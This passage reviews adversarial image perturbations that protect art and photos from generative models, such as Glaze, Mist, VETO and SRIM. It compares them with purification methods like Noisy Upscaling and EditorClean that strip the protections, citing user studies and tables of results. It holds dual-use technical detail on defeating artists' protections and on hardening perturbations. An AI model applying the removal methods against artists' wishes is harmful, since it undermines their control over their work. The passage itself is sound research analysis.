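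The Glaze team tried compressing pictures as JPEG files before upscaling them, and reported that Glaze withstood this. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* explains that the attack failed because JPEG compression leaves artifacts of its own, which the upscaler magnifies. The paper's method, Noisy Upscaling, adds Gaussian noise instead of compressing the picture. The noise disrupts the perturbation's fine pattern, and the upscaler then removes the noise, leaving no visible artifacts. An observer who knew the perturbation δ could still detect it under moderate noise, as the theorems on added noise show, but the upscaler was not trained to respond to it.

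Noisy Upscaling was the most effective of the four methods in the paper's user study. An extended version of IMPRESS, which needs access to the generator's internals, had no significant advantage over the simpler methods.

### General image-to-image models

Many image generators can also edit a picture by following a written instruction. In February 2026, Pleimling and colleagues reported using such models as purifiers by telling them, in ordinary words, to remove noise. Most of the models they tried work much like DiffPure, but add noise to the latent instead of the pixels and use the instruction to guide its removal. A strength setting controls how much noise they add.

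They ran eight case studies on six protection schemes. Three used Mist, each comparing the general models with a different specialized remover. The table gives the automatic results for FLUX, a model with 12 billion weights, and for DiffPure where they tested it. A successful removal raises the percentages for UnGANable and Mist and lowers the others.

| Scheme | What the percentage counts | Untreated | DiffPure | FLUX |
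|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable (against face manipulation) | Faces matched to the right person | 0% | 48.3% | 76.1% |
| Mist (against style copying) | Outputs with Van Gogh in the top three styles | 1.3% | – | 74.6% |
| SIREN (traces use in training) | Outputs traced to the marked pictures | 100% | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| PRC (watermark) | Marks detected | 100% | 28.0% | 25.8% |
| Tree-Ring (watermark) | Marks detected | 100% | – | 79.1% |
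| VINE (watermark) | Marks detected | 100% | 99.1% | 87.8% |

On the Van Gogh test, FLUX did considerably better than INSIGHT's 48.2% with less work. Even so, the classifier ranked Van Gogh first for only 4.1% of the outputs after FLUX. The generator had learned something like Van Gogh's style, but these figures don't measure how good the imitations were.

The two watermarks that FLUX removed least often, VINE and Tree-Ring, are both in a picture's broad patterns, as expected from the Gaussian example. But VINE's mark was strongest near the edges, and cropping away 0.7% of the picture cut detection to 6.6%. Pleimling and colleagues suggest that future protections use broad patterns without this weakness. Glaze and Nightshade may already do so in part, since Martin and colleagues found that both add energy to the broadest patterns.

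With the PRC mark, a better model eased the trade-off between removing the perturbation and keeping the picture. DiffPure and FLUX removed the mark about equally often, but the typical pixel error was about 21 levels out of 255 with DiffPure and 10 with FLUX. The trade-off remained within each model. When Pleimling and colleagues raised the strength setting, the models removed more of the PRC and SIREN marks, but picture quality fell.

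Of these six schemes, only Mist poisons a picture to mislead a model that trains on it. UnGANable interferes with editing, and the other four add a watermark for a detector to find. Removing a watermark differs from restoring features because a purifier can succeed by scrambling the mark in any way. The eight case studies, though varied, therefore provide less evidence about poisoning than a reader might expect from their number.

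### EditorClean and the damage done to clean pictures

*Purify Once, Edit Freely*, from March 2026, introduces EditorClean, which adapts a version of FLUX that fills in missing parts of pictures. EditorClean places the poisoned picture on the left half of a canvas and has the model fill the right half with the same scene without noise. Training used about 2,000 ordinary pictures with artificial noise and no poisoned ones. Before purifying a picture, EditorClean adds some Gaussian noise to break up the perturbation, as Noisy Upscaling does.

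The researchers tested it on AdvDM, Mist and four tools designed mainly to disrupt editing. They applied 2,100 edits to the pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and measured how closely each edited picture matched the same edit of the original. The table gives the match as PSNR (higher is better). The bottom row gives results for clean originals that they purified before editing, which shows how much damage each purifier does when there is no poison to remove.

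| Tool | Not purified | JPEG | IMPRESS | GrIDPure | EditorClean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 15.7 | 16.3 | 15.3 | 16.4 | 18.5 |
| AdvPaint | 13.8 | 16.9 | 13.7 | 16.5 | 19.4 |
| DiffusionGuard | 15.2 | 18.4 | 15.9 | 16.6 | 19.3 |
| Mist | 14.6 | 16.3 | 14.1 | 16.1 | 17.9 |
| PhotoGuard | 14.7 | 16.4 | 14.3 | 16.1 | 17.5 |
| SDS | 16.0 | 17.0 | 15.5 | 16.5 | 19.1 |
| None (clean originals) | – | 22.2 | 20.8 | 16.6 | 19.6 |

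GrIDPure scores almost the same on poisoned pictures as on clean ones, so it evidently removes nearly all of the poison's effect on editing, and its low scores come from its own changes to the picture. JPEG compression does little harm to clean pictures, which score 22.2, but it leaves enough poison to keep the scores for poisoned pictures between 16.3 and 18.4. EditorClean removes most of the poison and does less damage than GrIDPure, so it scores highest for all six tools.

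For five of the six, the edits were worse with IMPRESS than with no purification. This may be partly because the perturbations were strong. The perturbed pictures' average LPIPS distance from the originals ranged from 0.26 to 0.46, far above the limits of 0.05 in Glaze and 0.07 in Nightshade. IMPRESS keeps its result close to the poisoned picture, which can keep it far from the original when the poisoned picture is visibly distorted.

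The best amount of added noise also depended on the perturbation. Tripling the noise from its lowest level raised EditorClean's score from 16.8 to 18.3 for Mist, but lowered it from 19.6 to 18.9 for DiffusionGuard, which alters pictures less. A trainer who doesn't know which tool an artist used has to guess the level or try several. When the researchers halved the maximum change that the tools could make to each pixel value, EditorClean scored between 19.4 and 19.7 for all six tools, about the same as for clean pictures.

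They also ran two smaller training tests. In the first, they used DreamBooth to teach a generator 19 subjects. A classifier assigned 59% of the outputs to the right category with clean pictures, 35% with Mist and 61% after EditorClean. In the second, they used textual inversion to copy three artists' styles. A CLIP classifier recognized the right style in 99.7% of outputs with clean pictures, 0.7% with Mist, 90.3% after JPEG compression and 99.3% after EditorClean. The Glaze team's objection to such classifiers applies to these style results, and small losses in the brushwork can't be detected from a score so close to 100%.

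### When the trainer and poisoner use different models

A poisoner must compute the perturbation with a particular model before publishing the picture, and the trainer can then clean the picture with a different one. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* attributes much of EditorClean's success to this mismatch. The perturbations in the main test targeted Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has a different architecture from FLUX and may respond to different details.

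Editing the unpurified pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.0 instead of 1.5 hardly changed the scores, and four of the six fell slightly. Larger differences between models seemed to matter more. Five other editing systems, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro, edited unpurified poisoned pictures about as well as clean ones, though the evidence is a few examples.

The researchers then computed new perturbations against Step1X-Edit, an editor with the same general type of architecture as FLUX. EditorClean still raised the scores, from 17.7–20.1 to 22.6–23.0. A trainer may therefore only need a different model from the one used to compute the perturbations, even if both are of the same type.

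These tests don't isolate the effect of the mismatch. EditorClean also uses a large model, adds noise and was trained to remove it, and any of these could explain much of the gain. The comparison with GrIDPure doesn't settle the question either, because accounts of its model conflict. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* describes GrIDPure as relying on the same family of models as the target editors, whereas Zhao and colleagues describe it as using a separate diffusion model that isn't guided by text. A clearer test would be to compute one set of perturbations against EditorClean's own model and another against a different model, then purify both with EditorClean.

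Nightshade is also a reason to be cautious about relying on differences between the purifier and the poisoner's model, because its perturbations usually still worked on a different generator from the one used to make them. A purifier that responds to the same features as the poisoner's model might preserve the misleading ones, or even add more of the cat's features to the dog.

### Changing the training instead of the picture

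A trainer can also leave the picture largely unchanged and avoid learning from the poisoned part of the signal. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (Styborski, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, Safe-Zone Training. Textual inversion learns only a new "word", so the poison can do harm only by affecting what that word comes to mean.

They first looked at how much the word learns at each noise level. With almost no noise in the latent, the denoiser can't identify the noise, and its best prediction is close to zero whatever the caption. With almost pure noise, it can return its input. The caption hardly matters at either extreme, so the word learns mostly at low to middle levels. Many poisoning tools maximize the same prediction error over the same range of levels, so their perturbations also act mainly at low to middle levels.

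Safe-Zone Training therefore uses only the noisier levels. It also restricts learning to the object, because Styborski and colleagues found that poison spreads the word's meaning over the whole picture, including the background. The training minimizes the average of

‖(ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε) ⊙ M‖²,

which is the usual formula with a mask M that is 1 on the object, 0 elsewhere, and multiplied into the error cell by cell. Before training, the method compresses the pictures as JPEG files to weaken the perturbation, but it doesn't try to reconstruct the originals.

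Styborski and colleagues tested Safe-Zone Training against six kinds of poison and measured how similar the generated objects were to the real ones. Ordinary training scored 0.46 on clean pictures and an average of 0.21 on poisoned ones. Safe-Zone Training raised the poisoned score to 0.46. Most of the gain came from compression and masking, which reached 0.45 without the limit on noise levels. The full method scored 0.48 on clean pictures, so a small effect of the poison may remain.

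Two purifiers that redraw the picture did much worse, with averages of 0.19 and 0.24. The one that scored 0.24 also cut the score for clean pictures from 0.46 to 0.25, so, as with GrIDPure, almost all the damage came from the purifier rather than leftover poison.

One of the six poisons, like Glaze and Nightshade, pulls a picture's latent towards that of an unrelated picture. Using only the noisier levels barely helped against it, raising the score from 0.10 to 0.12, presumably because the latent is wrong before any noise is added. JPEG compression alone reached 0.33, and the full method reached 0.46.

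This method would be difficult to use for a base model. Textual inversion can skip the less noisy levels because the generator can already draw fine detail, but a base model has to learn that detail from those levels. Masking wouldn't help if the poison were in the dog itself, since the mask would keep the part with the features of a cat. It would also do little for a painter's style, which covers the whole canvas.

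An ordinary choice of training method can weaken a perturbation. Zhao and colleagues found that AdvDM and similar tools did less harm when fine-tuning left the generator's text encoder unchanged. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* reports that Glaze lost much of its effect when the researchers switched to another widely used fine-tuning program, before they tried to remove the perturbation.

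### When a plausible picture is enough

A purifier with a general model produces a picture that could have been the original. In one of Pleimling and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o returned faces that scored 0.64 for quality, compared with 0.54 for the originals. In another, it was given a picture of a white tiger wearing a crown and returned a picture of a slightly different one. EditorClean's results had average LPIPS distances of 0.11 to 0.30 from the originals. Nightshade aims to keep its poisoned pictures within 0.07 of the originals, so if EditorClean's distances for those pictures fell in the same range, purification would make them look less like the originals.

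Purified images can be good enough for a trainer who wants to edit a photograph or teach a generator what dogs look like. They should also work for many personal objects, as long as the purifier preserves the objects' shape, colours and markings.

None of these studies tested Nightshade, however, and none trained or updated a base model. Success at editing or personalization doesn't show that purification would work for base models, because a small share of failures could be enough to corrupt a concept. The published averages don't show how often a purifier fails on individual pictures.

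Computing time is another obstacle. EditorClean takes about a minute per picture on one graphics card. Purifying 600 million pictures would take about 10 million hours, or 67 times the processor time used to train the first version of Stable Diffusion. An update of 100,000 pictures would take about 1,700 hours, which a company could easily manage. For a full collection, the company would need a faster purifier or a detector to choose which pictures to purify. Purifying everything could also pass the purifier's biases, such as its tendency toward flawless faces, on to the new model.

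Someone copying a painter's style from 20 works can easily purify them all, but needs the original brushwork, which a purifier may remove or replace with generated strokes.

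## What people see after purification

Invented brushwork spoils an imitation only if people notice it, and automatic scores are a poor guide to what people notice. Two scores can also show very different gaps between the same results. Pleimling and colleagues tested two versions of a watermark remover called UnMarker, which scored 5.8 and 6.8 for distance from the watermarked pictures but 7.7 and 63.0 for visible quality (lower is better on both).

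Style is even harder to score, because researchers have no agreed measure of it. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, by Robert Hönig, Javier Rando, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, leaves style undefined and counts an imitation as successful if a human observer would say that it has the artist's style. Their user study is the most thorough test of purification that uses human judges.

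### Comparing imitations side by side

Hönig and colleagues chose ten artists with very different styles. Five are historical: Albrecht Dürer, Alphonse Mucha, Anna Ostroumova-Lebedeva, Edvard Munch and Edward Hopper. The other five are contemporary artists from the portfolio site ArtStation. The team checked that Stable Diffusion 2.1, the generator in the study, could not already imitate these five when prompted with their names.

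The researchers treated 18 pictures by each artist with each of three tools at strong settings. The tools were Glaze 1.1.1, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, which was designed to prevent fake pictures of real people. Anti-DreamBooth raises the denoiser's error, as part of Mist does, but it keeps fine-tuning the generator while it computes the perturbation, to anticipate what the trainer will do.

The team then fine-tuned the generator on the treated pictures, either as they were or after one of four purifications: adding a little noise, DiffPure with Stable Diffusion XL, the extended version of IMPRESS, or Noisy Upscaling, which adds noise and then removes it with an upscaler. Three tools and five ways of handling the pictures gave 15 combinations. Each resulting model generated pictures for ten prompts, such as "a shoe" and "a village in a thunderstorm".

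Raters on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw two pictures for the same prompt next to a gallery of the artist's real work. One picture came from a model trained on treated pictures and the other from a model trained on the untouched originals. The raters chose the picture with the higher quality and then, ignoring quality, the one that better fitted the artist's style. Five people judged each pair, so each artist received 50 votes per question for each combination:

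success rate = (votes for the picture from the model trained on treated art) / 50.

A rate of 50% means the raters had no overall preference, so the poison did no noticeable harm. A rate near 0% means the poison still worked.

This is a test of functional recovery for personalization, so it can't show pixel recovery or how purification would work for a base model.

Two equally bad imitations would also score 50%. To check for this, the researchers had people grade imitations made from untreated art on a five-point scale, and the graders rated more than 70% successful.

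Careless raters make purification look better than it is, because guessing pushes every score towards 50%. After answers in a pilot study were barely better than random, Hönig and colleagues added a training session, preliminary questions that made people look closely, and control pairs with an obvious answer, such as a picture and a noisy copy of it. They kept only raters who got at least 80% of the control pairs right.

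The results suggest that these measures worked. If a share g of the votes were 50/50 guesses, every combination would score at least g/2. Unpurified Mist pictures scored 9% for quality, so at most 18% of the votes were guesses. Removing that many guesses would lower Noisy Upscaling's quality score for Mist only from 42.8% to 41.2%.

### How close purification came

The table gives the average success rates across the ten artists, in percent.

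| Purification | Glaze, quality | Glaze, style | Mist, quality | Mist, style | Anti-DreamBooth, quality | Anti-DreamBooth, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 30.8 | 9.0 | 19.4 | 11.6 | 21.8 |
| Added noise | 29.6 | 35.4 | 21.0 | 35.4 | 20.6 | 31.2 |
| DiffPure | 32.0 | 37.6 | 35.8 | 37.4 | 26.6 | 31.0 |
| Extended IMPRESS | 35.4 | 27.8 | 37.4 | 31.6 | 32.2 | 28.6 |
| Noisy Upscaling | 39.4 | 41.6 | 42.8 | 44.2 | 45.0 | 44.0 |
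| Best of the four | 56.6 | 51.2 | 62.0 | 53.4 | 56.6 | 52.4 |

Noisy Upscaling did best against all three tools. When people saw an imitation made from poisoned art purified this way beside one made from clean art, they chose the first 41% of the time for Glaze, 44.5% for Anti-DreamBooth and 45.5% for Mist. These figures are medians across artists, with the two questions averaged.

Hönig and colleagues write that their best methods are on average indistinguishable from training on unprotected art. This is slightly too strong for Noisy Upscaling by itself, since all six of its averages are below 50%. The lowest, 39.4%, rests on 500 votes. Votes on the same pair are not independent, but even if the five raters had always agreed, leaving only 100 separate judgments, the gap to 50% would be about twice the typical chance error. The raters probably did see a small loss in quality, though a customer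 might not notice it without a better imitation for comparison.

The results varied widely between artists. With Noisy Upscaling, the average score on the two questions ranged from 21% to 56% for Glaze, from 17% to 57% for Mist and from 30% to 57% for Anti-DreamBooth. The same anonymous contemporary artist had the lowest score each time. Hönig and colleagues point out that the generator imitated this artist poorly even from untreated pictures. This only partly explains the low scores, because people comparing two poor imitations should choose each about half the time.

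Some of the variation may come from the raters. One task covered all 176 comparisons for one artist, and the researchers expected it to take 90 minutes, so presumably the same five people supplied all the votes for that artist and a different five judged the next. Artists can't tell from the average how well a tool protects their own work, and the tools offer no way to check.

### Choosing the best of several attempts

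The bottom row of the table uses, for each prompt, whichever of the four purified versions the raters liked best. Its scores are all above 50%, which seems to mean that the poison does not worsen the results of a copyist who tries several methods.

Much of this gain could be luck. If all four methods were equally good and each vote had a 35% chance of going to the picture from treated art, which is close to the real average, the most popular of the four would average 57% with five independent votes per picture. It would average 51% with ten votes, the number if both questions counted towards the choice. The actual figures, averaged over the two questions, were between 54% and 58%.

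The best method depends somewhat on the artist. For Ostroumova-Lebedeva's pictures treated with Mist, DiffPure averaged 53% and Noisy Upscaling 36%, while for Hopper's, DiffPure averaged 30% and Noisy Upscaling 38%. But a copyist who used the best single method for each artist would have averaged only one to three percentage points more than with Noisy Upscaling alone.

Copyists can generate several pictures and keep the best, and many probably do. But someone with the untouched originals can do the same, and the study gave the model trained on originals only one attempt per comparison. The bottom row therefore shows that selection can make up for the loss that remains after purification, not that purification removed it.

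### The Glaze team's reply

In a note on its website, the Glaze team agrees that Noisy Upscaling removed much of the protection from version 1, but objects that the method often damages the picture. The added noise makes the upscaler replace many of the artist's pixels with guesses, so removing more of Glaze also removes more of the style.

According to the team, the outcome depends on the kind of art. Smooth pictures with flat, clear colours are the most vulnerable, especially in styles the generator handles well, such as anime. Faces, textured art and high-contrast art lose more quality. This matters to artists because the lost details may be what distinguishes their work from similar work.

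The team presents sample pictures as evidence, without ratings. It made the first samples with its own version of the upscaler and acknowledges that the code from Hönig and colleagues produced better pictures, so some of the damage it first saw came from its own implementation.

The ratings for individual artists offer some support for the claim about texture. Mucha's posters have flat colours and clear outlines, while Dürer's work is full of fine lines. With Noisy Upscaling, Mucha scored 54% for Glaze and Dürer 32%. Mucha also scored higher for the other two tools, by 7 and 11 points. Two artists are too few to establish a rule, particularly if different people rated them.

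Hönig and colleagues also tested for damage directly by running Noisy Upscaling on untreated originals by six of the artists and asking people to compare the results with the originals. The raters preferred the processed version 50% of the time for quality and 48.3% for style, so on average they saw no loss. However, the test used only two works per artist. If five people judged each work, as in the main study, there were 60 votes per question, and chance could move the result by about 13 points either way. An average over six artists could also hide a loss for one with a heavily textured style.

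### Crowd workers or artists

Shan and colleagues had artists judge Glaze and warned that people on sites like Mechanical Turk may lack artistic expertise. Hönig and colleagues agree that artists would have been the ideal raters, but most of the artists they approached did not want to take part in a study that would show the limits of protective tools. A few acknowledged that the methods had copied their style, but too few for a statistical result.

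The researchers defend their choice by pointing out that ordinary people buy art. If buyers accept the imitation, the artist can lose work even if an expert would notice flaws. This is a good argument about lost income from work such as illustrations and book covers. It is weaker when the buyers are collectors or art directors, who know what to look for, and it doesn't address the concerns of artists who object to a bad copy of their style circulating under their name.

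Artists might be stricter judges than crowd workers because they notice brushwork, or more lenient towards a tool they rely on. Hönig and colleagues calculate that the original Glaze results would correspond to a success rate of at most 10% on their scale, whereas unpurified Glaze pictures in their own study reached 22% for quality and 31% for style. We can't tell from this difference which group is stricter, because the studies also used different fine-tuning programs and asked different questions. The Glaze study showed people four generated pictures and four originals and asked whether the imitation succeeded, while Hönig and colleagues asked which of two imitations was better. To isolate the effect of expertise, researchers would have to show the same pairs to both groups.

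### Two small studies with cats

Pleimling and colleagues also used human judges, but for a different task. They took 100 pictures of cats, treated them with the third version of Mist, and divided them into 20 groups of five. For each group, they used textual inversion to teach a generator the cats, then generated 50 pictures. They repeated this with the untreated pictures and with purified ones.

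In the first study, 15 people recruited through the site Prolific compared pictures from clean training with pictures from Mist training, with or without purification. Each condition had 20 pairs. Three people judged each pair on six questions, choosing one picture or calling the two similar, and the majority answer counted. The table shows how often the picture from clean training won on three of the questions.

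| What the other picture's model learned from | More detail | Better fit to "cat" | More realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mist pictures, not purified | 59% | 38% | 44% |
| Mist pictures after LightShed | 85% | 90% | 90% |
| Mist pictures after Noisy Upscaling | 93% | 60% | 85% |
| Mist pictures after GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | 18% |

Several of these percentages aren't multiples of 5%, so they can't be shares of 20 pairs. Pleimling and colleagues presumably left out pairs that the raters found similar or could not agree on, so each figure may be based on fewer than 20.

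People mostly preferred the cats from pictures GPT-4o had purified to the cats from clean pictures. In the second study, six other people compared GPT-4o with LightShed and Noisy Upscaling, again with 20 pairs each, and GPT-4o won at least 87% of the pairs on every question.

A higher rating than the clean pictures means that GPT-4o added something the raters liked, such as smoother fur or sharper eyes, and the generator learned it. It doesn't show that the clean pictures were recovered accurately. This is fine for someone who wants attractive cats, but someone copying a painter would get a style that GPT-4o had improved, which people might prefer but find less like the painter's.

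The top row of the table shows the results for Mist pictures that nobody purified. The resulting cats were noisier than the clean ones in every pair with a verdict, but the raters had no significant preference on the other questions. The generator still produced recognizable, realistic cats, perhaps because it could already do so before it was trained on the poisoned pictures. Mist did little harm beyond the noise, so a purifier had little else to repair. The lack of a significant difference between clean training and FLUX on the questions about content is therefore little evidence of how well FLUX removes poison.

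### The conflict over LightShed

In Pleimling and colleagues' first study, clean training beat LightShed in at least 85% of the pairs on all six questions. They conclude that LightShed fails to remove Mist. This conflicts with the effective removal that Foerster and colleagues report and the full restoration claimed on the LightShed project page.

Rivalry between the research groups probably doesn't explain the conflict. Murtuza Jadliwala co-wrote both papers, and the LightShed team supplied the trained network for the test. The questions don't explain it either, since Pleimling and colleagues modelled theirs on LightShed's. They also took their cat pictures from a collection that the LightShed team had used.

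The top row of the table suggests that LightShed damaged the images it was meant to clean. Pictures generated after training on its output lost to clean ones far more often than pictures generated after training on untouched Mist images did (90% against 38% on fit to "cat"). If LightShed had merely failed to remove the poison, the two rates should have been about equal. Subtracting a wrong estimate of the perturbation would cause such damage.

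One possible cause is image size. Pleimling and colleagues worked at 256 by 256 pixels and changed LightShed's output from its usual 512 by 512. A network trained to recognize a pattern at one scale may be less accurate at another. In Martin and colleagues' experiment, LightShed flagged enlarged static much less often than ordinary static. Another possibility is that LightShed was trained on an earlier version of Mist whose pattern differed from the third version's.

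The test also favoured the general models. Pleimling and colleagues enlarged the pictures with an upscaler before giving them to FLUX and GPT-4o, and they adjusted FLUX's settings for this task. They ran LightShed and Noisy Upscaling at default settings, without enlarging the pictures first.

Noisy Upscaling's poor result also suggests that the set-up affected the outcome, because the method had nearly cancelled Mist's effect in Hönig and colleagues' study. How the votes were counted explains only a little of this difference. If each rater had a 57% chance of preferring the clean picture, as in the earlier study, a majority of three would prefer it 60% of the time, but clean training won 93% of the decided pairs for detail. Its share would still be about 80% if the undecided pairs among the 20 were split evenly.

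A more likely cause is the amount of noise. Pleimling and colleagues used the Noisy Upscaling code that came with LightShed. This code adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, whereas Hönig and colleagues used 0.1. With too little noise, much of Mist's pattern may survive, and the upscaler may then sharpen it. That would explain why the pictures came out worse than they would have without purification.

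These differences leave LightShed's ability to remove Mist uncertain. Its strongest published claims are about Nightshade, which neither group of raters judged. A fair test would run LightShed at its normal picture size on paintings treated with the version of Mist it was trained on, then compare the resulting imitations with those made from untreated paintings. It would also include imitations made from unpurified Mist pictures, to distinguish poison LightShed left behind from damage it caused.

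## Experiments in which the poisoner answers

In most of the tests so far, the poisoner computed the perturbation without considering what a trainer might do to the picture afterwards. A poisoner who expects purification can plan for it by choosing the perturbation that works best on average over a set of likely purifications. Engineers call this method expectation over transformation. Let φ be a purification drawn at random from the set, and L the tool's ordinary loss, such as Nightshade's distance in feature space. The poisoner then looks for the δ that minimizes the average

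E_φ [ L(φ(x + δ)) ]

within the usual limit on visible change. At each step of the search, the computer draws a purification, applies it to the current poisoned picture, measures the loss on the result and adjusts δ to lower it. Over many steps, the search favours changes that survive purification.

Suppose a perturbation has strength a in fine detail and b in broad patterns, with a² + b² = 1. Fine detail moves the features twice as far as broad patterns of the same strength, so the total shift is 2a + b. Compression keeps a tenth of the fine detail and all of the broad patterns, which reduces the shift to 0.2a + b. The poisoner's best choice of a and b depends on how often they expect compression.

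| Poisoner expects compression | a | b | Shift without compression | Shift after compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.89 | 0.45 | 2.24 | 0.63 |
| Half the time | 0.74 | 0.67 | 2.15 | 0.82 |
| Always | 0.20 | 0.98 | 1.37 | 1.02 |

A poisoner who plans for compression half the time weakens the effect on uncompressed pictures by 4% and strengthens it on compressed ones by 31%. Planning only for compression weakens the effect on uncompressed pictures by 39%.

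Compression and resizing suit this method well because they are quick to compute, have few settings, and mostly remove fine detail, so one perturbation can survive many versions of them. JPEG compression includes a rounding step that has no useful gradient, but the poisoner can compress the image normally and ignore the rounding when calculating how to adjust δ.

### Why generative purifiers are harder to plan for

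DiffPure and similar purifiers run a large network many times. To work out how to change δ, the poisoner has to trace its effect back through every run. Park, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, ran out of memory when they traced a chain of 50 steps through a network with only 36 million weights, whereas FLUX has 12 billion. The purifier also adds new random noise in each run, so an adjustment that helps in one run may not help in the next. With a commercial model such as GPT-4o, the poisoner can't trace anything because the weights are secret.

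Even a poisoner with enough memory may be unable to improve the attack much. If a purifier turns the original and every faint variation of it into nearly the same image, as Liu and Wei's results suggest, no choice of δ will have much effect.

Pleimling and colleagues tested the case in which the poisoner knows exactly which purifier the trainer will use. They included their own image-to-image denoiser in the calculation of the perturbation for two very different protection schemes, and the denoiser still removed the perturbations easily. This is evidence that poisoners have trouble adapting to generative purifiers in this way, but the researchers wanted to show that their denoiser works, so they had little reason to search for the perturbations most likely to survive it.

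### Surviving an unknown resize

Resizing is also hard to plan for if the poisoner doesn't know how much the picture will shrink. People often share photos of 10 to 30 megapixels, which current image editors reduce to between 0.25 and 4 megapixels before editing them. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize*, calculate that a perturbation spread evenly over all frequencies keeps 1/s² of its energy when the photo's width and height shrink by a factor of s. At s = 4, about 6% is left. A perturbation computed on a shrunken copy and then enlarged survives better, but only when the photo is shrunk to about the size of that copy.

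Averaging over many sizes leaves a gap too. The optimizer gains most from the middle of the range, so it neglects the largest and smallest sizes. Guo and colleagues' tool, SRIM, therefore looks for the δ that maximizes the effect at the weakest size,

min over s of D_s(δ),

where D_s is the relative change in the encoder's latent after shrinking by s. Checking every size at every step would be slow. SRIM instead covers the range with a few sizes (six for a 12-megapixel photo), works on one at each step, and picks the weakest most often.

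The test used 160 photos and two editing instructions. The table gives results for a small version of the editor FLUX.2, measured as the LPIPS distance between its edit of the poisoned photo and the same edit of the clean one. A higher number means the poison disrupted the edit more.

| Perturbation | s = 2 | s = 3 | s = 4 | s = 6 | s = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mist, computed at one megapixel | 0.222 | 0.201 | 0.168 | 0.128 | 0.097 |
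| Mist, averaged over sizes | 0.323 | 0.319 | 0.307 | 0.274 | 0.192 |
| SRIM's loss, averaged over sizes | 0.473 | 0.494 | 0.518 | 0.502 | 0.382 |
| SRIM | 0.463 | 0.487 | 0.514 | 0.515 | 0.466 |

More than half of SRIM's lead over the averaged version of Mist comes from its loss, which pushes the latent away from its original position in any direction, whereas Mist pulls it towards a fixed pattern. Including the extreme sizes accounts for the rest. Picking the weakest size most often seems to add nothing, because in a smaller test an almost even choice among the sizes scored 0.406 at the weakest size, compared with 0.398 for SRIM.

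SRIM was designed to withstand resizing but not compression, and JPEG compression cut its weakest score from 0.398 to 0.150. Adding noise before the compression cut that score to 0.077, barely above the 0.070 for the averaged version of Mist.

### VETO and current editors

Current editors such as FLUX.2 can take a person from a single photo and place them in a new scene without any fine-tuning. They do this through attention, in which each patch of the new picture assigns weights to the patches of the source photo and draws most heavily on those with the highest weights. Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026), in *VETO*, interfere with this step. Their perturbation maximizes the entropy

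−Σ A_ij log A_ij,

where A_ij is the weight that patch i of the new picture gives to patch j of the source, plus the same quantity for attention in the other direction. When entropy is high, the weights are spread over many patches, and the editor can't pick out the details it needs. The poisoner doesn't have to guess the editing instruction.

On 300 editing tasks with FLUX.2, VETO reduced the share of successful edits from 81% to 3.33%, as judged by a language model. VETO changed each pixel value by at most 4 out of 255. The same perturbations kept the success rate between 1% and 6% on four other versions of FLUX.2, including a smaller one.

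Cropping or JPEG compression could weaken this protection substantially. Grebe and colleagues then averaged over random transformations and doubled the limit on pixel changes. Edits succeeded only 3% as often as with unprotected photos when the protected photos were left unprocessed. This rose to 31% on average after cropping, resizing, rotation or compression, and to 55% after compression followed by resizing, which they used to imitate what social media sites do to uploads. Uploading a photo could therefore remove much of its protection before anyone tries to. GrIDPure was much harder to withstand than this ordinary processing.

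VETO acts during image editing and isn't designed to teach a model anything false. Its results are therefore better evidence of how a perturbation can survive processing than of what a model would learn from training on the images.

### A network that generates the poison

Averaging over purifications makes each picture slow to poison. MetaCloak, which does this, took 1,667 seconds per picture in Park and colleagues' tests, including about 1,080 seconds of preparation that pictures of the same subject can share. Park and colleagues moved the work into training by building a protective diffusion model, a small network that turns random noise into a perturbation for a given picture. Training took about 34 hours of processor time, after which the model makes each perturbation in 1.04 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

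The network first learned to imitate 10,000 perturbations from a slow optimizer. Park and colleagues then trained it on its own perturbations, applying JPEG compression, resizing, added noise or nothing before measuring the loss

−⟨r_p, r_t⟩ / ‖r_t‖.

Here r_p is the denoiser's error (its predicted noise minus the actual noise) on the poisoned picture, and r_t is its average error on one fixed target picture. Minimizing this loss pushes the denoiser's errors on all poisoned pictures in the same direction.

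The shared direction matters more than the size of the error. AdvDM makes the error larger in any direction. When Park and colleagues compared AdvDM's loss with their own, using the same optimizer, AdvDM's raised the error from 40.5 to 57.4 and theirs raised it to 52.1. They then fine-tuned a generator on the poisoned faces and scored how well it reproduced each person, with 0 meaning not at all. The score was 0.406 for clean pictures, 0.346 with AdvDM's loss, and 0.069 with theirs. Errors in different directions probably cancel during fine-tuning, which is also why Nightshade uses generated cats as targets instead of varied photographs.

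The next table shows the results after purification. For faces, it gives the same score, which combines likeness to the person with the share of outputs that contain a detectable face. For artworks, it gives an automatic measure of similarity to the artist's style. Lower numbers mean more of the protection survived. The clean pictures went through the same purifications.

| Purification | Clean, faces | MetaCloak, faces | Protective model, faces | Clean, art | MetaCloak, art | Protective model, art |
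|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.406 | 0.321 | 0.070 | 0.414 | 0.348 | 0.145 |
| JPEG | 0.420 | 0.338 | 0.123 | 0.398 | 0.393 | 0.280 |
| Resizing (bilinear) | 0.415 | 0.339 | 0.176 | 0.375 | 0.315 | 0.278 |
| WebP compression | 0.437 | 0.404 | 0.221 | 0.398 | 0.378 | 0.281 |
| Blurring | 0.400 | 0.323 | 0.165 | 0.387 | 0.323 | 0.260 |
| Noisy Upscaling | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.411 | 0.402 | 0.399 | 0.400 |
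| FLUX | 0.389 | 0.376 | 0.373 | 0.362 | 0.368 | 0.368 |

The network was not trained on WebP compression or blurring, so it learned more than a defence against particular file formats. But light processing weakened the protection of artworks much more than that of faces. JPEG compression left 88% of the protection for faces and 44% for artworks, measured as the gap between poisoned and clean pictures.

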